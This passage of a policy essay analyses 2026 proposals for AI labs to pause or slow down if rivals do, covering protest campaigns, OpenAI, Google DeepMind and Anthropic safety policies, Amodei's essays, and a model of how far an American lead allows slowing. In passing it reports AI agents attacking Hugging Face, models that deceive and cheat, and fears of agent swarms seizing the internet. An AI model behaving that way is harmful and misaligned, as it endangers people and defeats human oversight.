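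The campaign also exaggerated what Amodei had said. In its March announcement, it claimed he told Davos that he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible. Stop The AI Race later claimed he had promised to "figure something out". Neither phrase is in the transcript of the joint panel. Amodei may have used them elsewhere that week, but on the panel he talked about slowing down, not pausing.

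### Why willingness is not enough

The organisers hold that a lab head who expresses willingness has not yet committed to anything. Before the July march, Trazzi made this point about Anthropic, which had written a month earlier that it expected to slow down or pause if others verifiably did so. He said a company that "expects" to do something "isn't actually committing". *You should come to The AI Protest* told lab employees that their companies had "gestured at this in principle" but had not committed to it.

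The distinction is sound, because an expectation is a forecast, and someone whose forecast turns out wrong has not broken a promise. A chief executive who says "we will" gives employees, journalists and rivals something to hold the company to. But the campaign itself complained that Anthropic had in February dropped an earlier commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous. A company that can withdraw a written policy can also withdraw a promise made aloud to marchers outside its door, so the promise would make it harder, but not impossible, to back out.

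The demand's wording creates a further difficulty. If four labs each promise to stop once the other three have stopped, all four can keep racing indefinitely without breaking their word, because nobody's condition is met. They could also all stop together, but the promises alone don't bring that about. The National Popular Vote compact avoids this problem because it takes effect once enough states have signed on. Trazzi's original wording was closer to that, since it required the other companies only to *agree* to halt. The marchers' later version requires every other lab to have "credibly" stopped, which protects against cheating but doesn't settle who stops first. A lab that wanted to be taken seriously could combine the two approaches, using signatures to set a common date and inspections to decide whether the pause continues.

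The March announcement asked for "independent auditors ensuring compliance" but did not say who would appoint them, what they could inspect, or what a lab would have to do to fail. A fuller design comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose Nate Soares spoke at the first San Francisco march. They propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research while leaving today's safe applications in use. They treat verification as central because the parties do not trust one another.

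Limits on the scale of training are fairly easy to inspect, since a very large run needs a great many chips in buildings that are hard to hide. Research is harder to watch, because a few people can do it with a whiteboard. An auditor can enter a company in San Francisco if the company agrees, but entering one in Beijing would require the Chinese government's consent. Hassabis told Chang that the best Chinese companies might be only six months behind, according to a summary of the interview, Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), so a check that excluded them would not satisfy him.

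### Would it be better to ask for lobbying?

Mikhail Samin, who shares Trazzi's fear that AI could kill everyone, objected to the demand in the first days of the hunger strike. He thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that all the other major companies would agree to stop unless the US government told them to, so DeepMind's condition would never be met and its promise would be useful only as a statement of its position. Samin asked why Trazzi did not instead press the labs to ask the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same.

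Samin also objected to the method, arguing that a hunger strike works when the target must either give in or look like a villain, and that a few outsiders could not put an AI company in that position. Others said that the threat is empty unless the striker intends to die, and that dying would throw away a life that could do more good in other ways.

Trazzi replied that Samin's criticism applied mostly to Reichstadter's strike. He said his own demand was reasonable given what Hassabis had already said about AI safety, and he thought DeepMind would grant it. He denied casting Hassabis as a villain. He also listed early results, including two articles in Business Insider, three interviews in a day and encouragement from Google DeepMind employees, and offered to reassess at the end of the year. In January he released a 22-minute documentary, which he presented in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The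 AI Race* as his best answer to Samin.

Hassabis's "I think so", the same month, partly bears out Trazzi's prediction but doesn't answer the point about governments. Another participant came closer to answering it by using the objection in the campaign's favour. Because the other companies would not agree, this participant argued, DeepMind would give up almost nothing by making the promise, so it might well make it, and the campaign would win a great deal of publicity. Samin was not persuaded, because a promise to halt only if everyone else does would not bring about a halt.

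PauseAI defends the demand on different grounds, arguing that a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand". It also argues that "a pause is impossible" is a self-fulfilling belief, because people who are sure the race can't be stopped don't try to stop it. On this view the promise is a step towards government action. If every lab had publicly said it would accept a general halt, a minister would find it easier to halt frontier training, and the labs would find it awkward to lobby against a law that did so.

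That is plausible, but Samin's alternative has an advantage that his critics did not address. Outsiders can see within months whether a company has asked a government for a general halt, which bills it has supported and what its lobbyists have opposed, whereas they can't test a conditional promise until the condition is met, which may never happen. A lab could also do both, by stating its terms and lobbying for the law that would meet them. If it only stated its terms, people might suspect that it was counting on the condition never being met.

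The campaign later directed its demands at governments. After Amodei and Altman called for government help in pacing AI, Stop The AI Race complained that Washington had not responded and announced a march to San Francisco's City Hall. It wanted the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause on frontier development in the city. San Francisco has no authority over Google DeepMind in London or any lab in China, so even a citywide pause would not have met the condition Hassabis set at Davos.

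## Company safety policies whose limits depend on competitors

The lab heads at Davos put nothing in writing, but their companies had already published policies whose limits depend on what competitors do. Most of these are frontier safety policies, in which a lab lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards each one requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its later report, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists twelve companies with such a policy.

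A lab that offers to stop if its rivals stop is still pressing ahead, while a lab that says it may loosen its limits if its rivals do not keep theirs is holding back. If every lab could see what the others were doing, the two positions might be equivalent, since a lab that stops if and only if its rivals stop is making both statements.

A clause may require a lab to stop only if its rivals stop, or let it drop its limits only if its rivals drop theirs. A lab that can't tell what its rivals are doing carries on under the first kind of clause and keeps its limits under the second. Labs see little of one another's unreleased models, so what a clause requires when rivals' actions are unknown may matter more than the condition itself.

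### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The oldest clause is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI said it would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

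No lab has made a more generous promise in writing, but under this clause only OpenAI would stop, and it would then help its rival continue. The clause resembles "we will stop if you stop" only loosely. OpenAI's restraint depends on the rival's good conduct, so the clause does not apply if the leading lab is careless.

OpenAI would also decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and whether it was ahead. Amodei's Davos forecast of one or two years falls within the Charter's window. Even if OpenAI had accepted that forecast and fully trusted Anthropic, it could have avoided any obligation by replying that it was just as close itself, so the promise may never apply in a tight race.

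In February 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the OpenAI essay that the first pause letter quoted, still cited the clause as a safeguard against racing. OpenAI's April 2026 principles omit the promise, and Euronews (2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside. Altman had written that month that the answer to the lure of AGI was to share the technology widely, so that "no one" has "the ring". His remark points to a real objection to the clause, since two leading labs working on one project would concentrate a great deal of power. OpenAI left the Charter on its website after publishing the new principles, so the promise is still public, but it would be unwise to count on it.

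### Permission to loosen at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has a clause that works in the opposite direction. The latest version is Version 2, dated April 15, 2025. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May 2026 that the framework "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks, and in August the company applied it to Astra, a model whose hacking abilities led to a partial halt.

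In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI must first confirm that the wider risks have actually changed, and judge that loosening its requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the loosening and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

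The case for such a clause is that once anyone can download a model that helps make a pathogen, refusing to give the same help in ChatGPT stops few people, while strict filters still hinder honest biologists. The clause is also easier to apply fairly than a promise to stop, because releases, unlike pauses, are public.

Under the test of added risk, several labs could each add a small risk that becomes large in total. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless release raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 percent to 5 percent, and that OpenAI's loosening would add another 0.2 percentage points. OpenAI could fairly call that increase small. If five labs reason the same way, together they add a full percentage point, as much as the whole risk before the release, and each can still call its own share small. The rule about staying more protective than the rival limits how far OpenAI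 can loosen its safeguards, but that limit depends on how careless the most careless developer is.

Google DeepMind used broader wording in Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025), reproduced in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). The company argued that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless all relevant developers use them. It called these safeguards recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether" others "adopt similar protocols".

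Securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, is an example. If five labs have equally dangerous models and one leaves its weights unguarded, a thief needs only that one. The argument is sound for theft but much weaker for a lab's loss of control over its own model, because a lab's precautions against that protect everyone whatever the others do. Google's sentence didn't distinguish between these cases. Its condition was met if others merely failed to adopt something similar, whereas OpenAI's requires a rival to do something reckless first.

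That sentence comes from a version that Google has since replaced, so it can't be cited as current policy. The text in force in late 2026 is Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on April 17, 2026. It has a new section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the section thin and objects that Google still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

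### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of these documents, in September 2023. Anthropic said then that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the company's safety procedures fell behind, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

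Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also had an exception. If another developer passed one of the policy's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Like OpenAI's clause, the exception kept restraint as the default but let the company relax it in response to a competitor.

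The third version, in force from February 24, 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

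Whether this broke a promise is disputed. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing for himself in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was making commitments it could not later abandon. A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that if Anthropic had meant its commitments to depend on other developers, it could have written that. The commenter called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

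Karnofsky is right that the exception existed, but it applied only if a rival raced past a threshold without safeguards, and Anthropic did not claim that anything like this had happened. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Instead of using the exception, the company changed its default from holding back unless rivals were shown to be reckless to going ahead unless they were shown to be careful. The commenter has the stronger argument on that point.

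Others worried about the example set by Anthropic's rewritten policy. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, credited the company with being honest about its constraints but feared that other labs would weaken their own policies in turn. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* judged that the labs' frameworks in general had "weak teeth" and recommended that Anthropic reverse changes made in the rewrite.

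### What Anthropic promises now

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. Its Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors", sets out three scenarios, two of which can require a delay.

In the first case, Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and considers a lead of less than two months insignificant. If it stopped completely while its rivals kept up their pace, it could resume after four months even if its safety argument was still weak.

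In the second scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors with highly capable models, or close to having them, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can. The obligation does not apply if even one of these competitors is careless, or is so secretive that Anthropic lacks strong evidence about it. Anthropic admits that "in many cases" it will not have enough information to know whether a scenario applies.

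The third applies when a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to catch up, but not necessarily a delay.

Appendix A makes Anthropic's caution depend on its rivals' progress and their caution, never directly on whether they have paused, so none of this amounts to a promise to stop if they stop. If every rival halted short of a highly capable model while Anthropic was about to finish one, Anthropic would be in the lead. The first scenario would then apply, and Anthropic would need its strong safety argument. Once it had the argument, it could continue alone.

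In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate, but rivals cannot rely on an option to pause. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November.

The term "highly capable" became important that same month. A model qualifies if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated research. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress has doubled or is expected to double, plausibly in large part because of automation, and this seems likely to lead to still faster progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that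 it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

If the expected models are close, the first half of the first scenario may already hold. The second half requires clear evidence that no competitor is near, which would be hard to show with several labs so close together. IT之家 reported in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) that Anthropic told investors it was still evaluating the implications, and that it had said on November 2 it was considering a further revision of the policy to keep frontier development under human control.

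### The clauses under the six questions

The Anthropic column below covers the second scenario, which is the closest any of these policies comes to a matching promise. The Google column uses the 2025 wording, which has since been replaced.

| Question | OpenAI, Charter | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Google, Version 2.0 | Anthropic, Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direction** | Stop if a careful rival is ahead | Loosen if a rival is careless | Hold back less if others do | Delay if all rivals are careful |
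| **Who is bound?** | OpenAI | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
| **What act?** | Stop competing, start helping | Lower safeguards | Leave some protocols unadopted | Delay until precautions match |
| **Whose conduct counts?** | One project close to AGI | Any one frontier developer | Relevant developers across the field | Every rival with a highly capable model, or close to one |
| **How would anyone check?** | Not stated | OpenAI confirms the change in risk | Not stated | Anthropic's "best efforts" |
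| **How long?** | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Until Anthropic catches up |
| **What is written?** | 2018 text, missing from the 2026 principles | Text of April 2025, still in use | Replaced by later versions | Text of July 2026, in force |

Each company in the table decides for itself whether the condition in its promise has been met, and it can rewrite the policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so rivals might get no advance notice.

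### If a rival releases a dangerous model

Suppose a fictional lab, Tarnbrook, publishes an open-weight model that can guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a biological weapon. The model has no safeguards, and nobody can recall it.

OpenAI's Charter would not require OpenAI to do anything, because Tarnbrook is not a safety-conscious project. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could lower its safeguards on biology but not on hacking, because Tarnbrook has changed nothing there. An internal Safety Advisory Group would make a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI would have to announce the change and share information to support its claim that it was still more careful than Tarnbrook.

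Under the 2025 wording of its framework, Google could cite Tarnbrook as a reason not to adopt some of the protections it recommends to the industry. Google's own safety councils would review the response. The framework did not require Google to announce such a decision, and Google stated only an aim to inform governments if one of its models posed a serious danger that the company had not dealt with.

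Anthropic has the least room to loosen its protections in this case. It lists its protections against amateurs making biological weapons among the plans it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do, and writes that it will keep "equally or more robust measures" in place. Tarnbrook's release does not change that unless Anthropic rewrites the policy.

If Tarnbrook's model could also automate AI research, it would count as highly capable, and Anthropic could no longer say that all rivals with highly capable models were careful. Anthropic would then have no duty to delay until it matched the careful ones. It could go ahead with a risky model by arguing that the model added little to the danger Tarnbrook had already created. If that argument played a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust would have to approve the risk report, in addition to the chief executive and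 the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Anthropic would also have to publish how its models and safeguards compared with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expected from going ahead, and what it had done to warn the public and seek regulation. OpenAI and Google would have to publish less. But Anthropic's comparison would go in a risk report, which it publishes every three to six months and may redact, so the public might not learn the reasoning until well after the model was in use.

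Outside reviewers can narrow that gap. METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's August 2026 report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, while the policy requires a factor of 2. The public version gave the speedup only as "less than a factor of 2".

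## Anthropic's statements on slowing down if China does

Anthropic's safety policy ties the company's caution to how advanced and how careful its rivals are. In 2026 its leaders also discussed, in essays, posts and interviews, what Anthropic and the United States should do if China slowed down too. In January Dario Amodei saw no way to persuade authoritarian states to stop, but by December he thought a global pause that included China was worth attempting.

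### From "untenable" to an option to pause

On January 26, Amodei published a 20,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". Amodei argued that powerful AI is so simple to make that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation. He also argued that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped. In his view, the technology is worth too much to them and nobody has a way to enforce a halt, so "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop." Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

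The enforcement point is the weakest part of this argument. The recipe may be simple, but it takes an enormous number of advanced chips, which Amodei himself thought outsiders could control. In the same essay, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, he wrote that China was several years behind the United States in making such chips in quantity, and that there was no reason to give its AI industry "a giant boost" during that time. In January, then, he treated the chip shortage as a reason to hold China back rather than as a means of making a deal with it. But if governments can track chips well enough to keep them out of China, they can probably also use them to check whether a country has stopped large training runs.

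In February he told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he would welcome a slowdown by both sides if they could verify and enforce it. This is consistent with the January essay, in which he doubted that such a deal was possible but not that it would be good. His statement to Douthat also makes clear what he would want if rivals agreed to slow down, which a refusal citing rivals does not.

Anthropic took this further in June, in a post by co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro, who wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. According to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), Anthropic wrote that a real pause would need major AI companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. The headline goes too far, since Anthropic asked only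 for the option of a pause.

Under the San Francisco marchers' demand, each lab could wait for the others to stop first. Stopping "at the same time" removes that difficulty. In June, Anthropic said it expected to pause if others verifiably did. This is close to a conditional offer, though Trazzi criticised it as no commitment.

Amodei's other main concern in June was how slowly government moves. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

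### The three steps of September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for now wanting a slowdown. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

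Amodei was also under pressure from his own staff. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company "is acting responsibly". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the post, which had 172 million views. Amodei's essay came out four days after the resignation. The timing suggests that the resignation had some influence, though Amodei could hardly have written such an essay from scratch in four days.

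He also argued that researchers could now make better use of the extra time. He wrote that studying the risks of AI models in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 could deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, which made them a "gold mine" for safety researchers. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

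Anthropic promised to take only the first of the three steps, embedding outside evaluators, unilaterally. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei called this the key to verifying any promise about pace, and Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. Their presence could in principle let OpenAI find out whether Anthropic had slowed. Anthropic could not learn the same about a lab without evaluators, so Amodei also asked governments to require them at every frontier company.

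In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, which is the antitrust problem that Felstead describes. Since Anthropic would be one of these companies, it is fair to read this step as willingness to slow down if the others do. But Amodei did not say how far Anthropic would slow down if OpenAI and Google did.

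In the third step, the governments of the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. Amodei added that the steps need not happen strictly in order.

In *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, published in the French journal Le Grand Continent, Puel (2026) noted how far Amodei had moved since January. Puel called the unilateral measures modest, but also the first that any lab had committed to without coordination. They are modest, but Anthropic's own promise to pause, which it dropped in February, came earlier.

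### How far a lead lets democracies slow down

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei as saying that, if China does not take part in a slowdown, the democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead.

Suppose American labs are six months ahead and labs in both countries progress at the same constant speed. If the American labs then drop to half speed, their lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after twelve months. In general, the lead lasts for its original length divided by the fraction of speed given up. The table shows the results for the four-month gap that Mozilla estimated, the six months that Hassabis mentioned at Davos and the nine months that Ahmed reported as possible.

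| American lead | Full stop | Half speed | Nine-tenths speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 40 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 60 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 90 months |

A six-month lead lets the labs delay by six months in total, even if they spread the slowdown over a longer period. After twelve months at half speed, they have made six months of progress and are six months behind where they would have been. They are also six months behind after sixty months at nine-tenths speed, when they have made 54 months of progress.

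That is well short of the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for. By his rule, the democracies could gain a year only if they led by at least a year or China also slowed down. American labs running at half speed would need two years to gain one year of delay. For a six-month lead to last those two years, Chinese labs could run at no more than three-quarters of their normal speed. To gain two years of delay, American labs would have to run at half speed for four years, and Chinese labs could run at no more than five-eighths of their normal speed.

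The calculation is the same whether China slows to that speed by agreement or for lack of chips. This explains why Amodei called for slowing down while also asking Washington to keep chips from China.

The assumption of constant speed makes the limit too strict in one respect, because Chinese labs learn partly from American models, for instance through distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If those American models improve more slowly, Chinese progress should slow too, and the lead should last longer than the table shows. But the limit may be too loose if AI research is about to speed itself up. A rival that catches up just before then could benefit from the acceleration first, and returning to full speed might not be enough to catch it.

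Using up the whole lead is also risky in itself, because it leaves the two sides nearly level. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* presents a model in which a race is hardest to avoid when the sides are close. Slowing down until the lead is gone could therefore make a later agreement harder to reach.

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects to treating the lead as a single number. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other uses AI in more factories, hospitals and government offices. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. He would rather ask whether one side can do something the other cannot counter, such as a cyberattack on weapons and infrastructure. This is a good criticism of the limit as a rule for policy, because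 a government that wanted to slow down by exactly as much as its lead allowed would have to measure that lead, and the published estimates for 2026 already differ by a factor of two.

### The proposed law and the 14-day wait

In Part 2 of the essay, published at the end of November, Amodei outlined a law for frontier AI. Under its five principles, labs would assess risks, submit to tests and audits, accept embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI improves itself, and manage the pace of the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

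A law of this kind would get American labs to slow down together, as a conditional offer tries to do. No lab would have to trust the others or wait for them to move first, because all would face the same rules. The law would not bind Chinese labs, so American labs could still slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

Anthropic also promised to begin a shorter version of the wait without action by Congress. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic called this an experiment and a "first small step". Its researchers can meanwhile keep using the previous model, and the wording, which Häggström quotes in full, does not prevent them from using the new one for safety research.

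Häggström, who found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless, assumed that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits total 84 days. The real delay would be shorter because work continues during the waits, so even a six-month lead would easily cover it. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days. Unless each wait delayed work by much less than its full length, American labs would then be slowing by more than six months, and by Amodei's own rule they could not do that unless China slowed too.

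Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, but would accept 60 to 90 days if the law bound every American lab. That difference is the nearest thing to a figure for how much rivals' participation matters to Anthropic. The comparison is rough, because the longer wait would apply only to a much stronger model and Anthropic may extend the 14 days, but it is more informative than a general statement of willingness.

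Amodei's case for acting first is that one company's good practices spread because employees and customers reward them, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He tells new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to let the companies they turned down know. Almost without fail, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. This mechanism needs no agreement or inspectors. It probably works best for practices that demand little of a company, such as publishing a risk report, and less well for a long delay, because a rival that doesn't delay gains customers and may gain recruits who want to work on the best model.

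Part 2 also contains a promise, in brackets, that does not depend on rivals. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this is stronger than anything in Anthropic's current safety policy. But the policy does not include this promise, and nobody outside the company can observe the change in its leaders' beliefs that would trigger it.

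### "Undesirable" in November, "then yes" in December

On Sunday, December 6, Amodei wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause unilaterally. But if there were "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China", he wrote, "then yes, we should do it." He thought such a pause was very unlikely, and especially unlikely to last long, "but we should try" (International Business Times, *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development*, 2026). *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that he believed a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety.

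About a week earlier, in Part 2, he had called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The two statements are fairly easy to reconcile on feasibility, because something very unlikely is infeasible in the ordinary sense but can still be worth trying if success would be valuable enough.

The word "undesirable" is harder to explain. In November Amodei gave three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI brings great benefits, and it can be built safely. If China verifiably stops too, the first reason mostly no longer applies. The other two still do, because a global pause would delay new medicines as much as an American one, and if AI can be built safely, a pause may not be needed.

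The statements are most easily reconciled if Amodei meant in November a realistic pause, with China outside it. The benefits would then still count against a global pause, but an extra year or two of safety research would count for more. He had already written in September that this much time could greatly reduce the risk, so the December post follows from views he already held. But the November sentence makes no exception for a global pause, and anyone who had read only Part 2 would have concluded that he opposed one. Either he had left out an important qualification or he had changed his mind. The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) mentions recent AI breakthroughs that had raised fears about encryption, which may have made a pause seem more urgent, but it is unclear why Amodei wrote when he did.

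The December sentence is the closest Amodei has come to a conditional offer to pause, but it falls short of one. In "We should do it," he judged that a pause would be right but did not promise that Anthropic would stop. "We" must include Anthropic, since the sentence begins with what Anthropic should not do alone, but it also covers an industry that Amodei can't bind. He did not explain whether a pause would stop training, releases or both. The condition is as demanding as it could be, because a "truly global" pause fails if a single country stays out. He also required the pause to be "verifiable" without giving a method, and evaluators embedded at American labs could not verify a pause in China.

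Taken together, the three statements divide the work as follows.

| | What Anthropic does alone | What labs would do together | What Amodei leaves to governments and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **September** | Admit embedded evaluators | Agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Require evaluators everywhere, support coordination, restrict chips, seek agreement with authoritarian states |
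| **November** | Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Follow the same law | Pass the law, pursue safety talks with China, keep export controls |
| **December** | No pause | No pause by American labs alone | A global, verifiable pause |

Anthropic's own contributions are evaluators and a short wait. Every larger slowdown depends on what others do, and the pause depends on the most people. One would expect a company in a prisoner's dilemma to set such conditions, but they also mean Anthropic has given up little so far.

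Amodei did not expect the global pause. In the same post, he described a "more realistic" future in which the world slows down without one. Democracies would regulate their own labs, while export controls, action against distillation and better security at the labs would "slow down China enough that we can afford the pacing in democracies". China would also hold itself back a little, because AI would be a political threat to the Communist Party, much as the country's technology industry once was. The two sides would negotiate over some things, such as hotlines for reporting incidents and a ban on the most horrific military uses.

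In this future, China slows its frontier AI because others deny it chips and because its rulers worry about their own position, not because it has agreed to slow in return for an American slowdown. Amodei's realistic plan therefore applies the lead limit, with export controls providing the extra time.

### Asking for cooperation while holding China back

Critics in both countries objected that Amodei was asking China to cooperate while trying to weaken it. In the September essay he sided with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who saw a "grave danger" to America and everyone else if China took the lead in AI. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Chinese researchers accused him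 of wanting cooperation and containment at once. One of them, Xiang Ligang, pointed out that Amodei accepted the eventual need to work with China while openly trying to widen the American lead. China's commerce ministry also reacted with hostility, according to Stan.

Some American critics agreed. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for an "AI Cold War" and noted that he had told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign"* (2026) reported that, in the same round of publicity, Amodei called the speed of AI progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down".

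Bauschard makes the more worrying argument that a large American lead could provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. Americans may see their lead as giving them time to be careful, while China could see it as "a closing window". He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. If so, export controls that add months to the lead could still make the world more dangerous.

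Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI in general could escape human control but assuming that China's AI will be an obedient tool of the state. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with drones. Bauschard has a stronger point when he complains that Amodei asserts the military danger more than he demonstrates it, since drones also need minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains.

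Other critics thought the plan too generous to Beijing. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who treats AI as a race to be won. Amodei's answer is the lead limit, under which American labs would stop slowing down before China overtook them. This works only if the labs can tell when they have reached that point.

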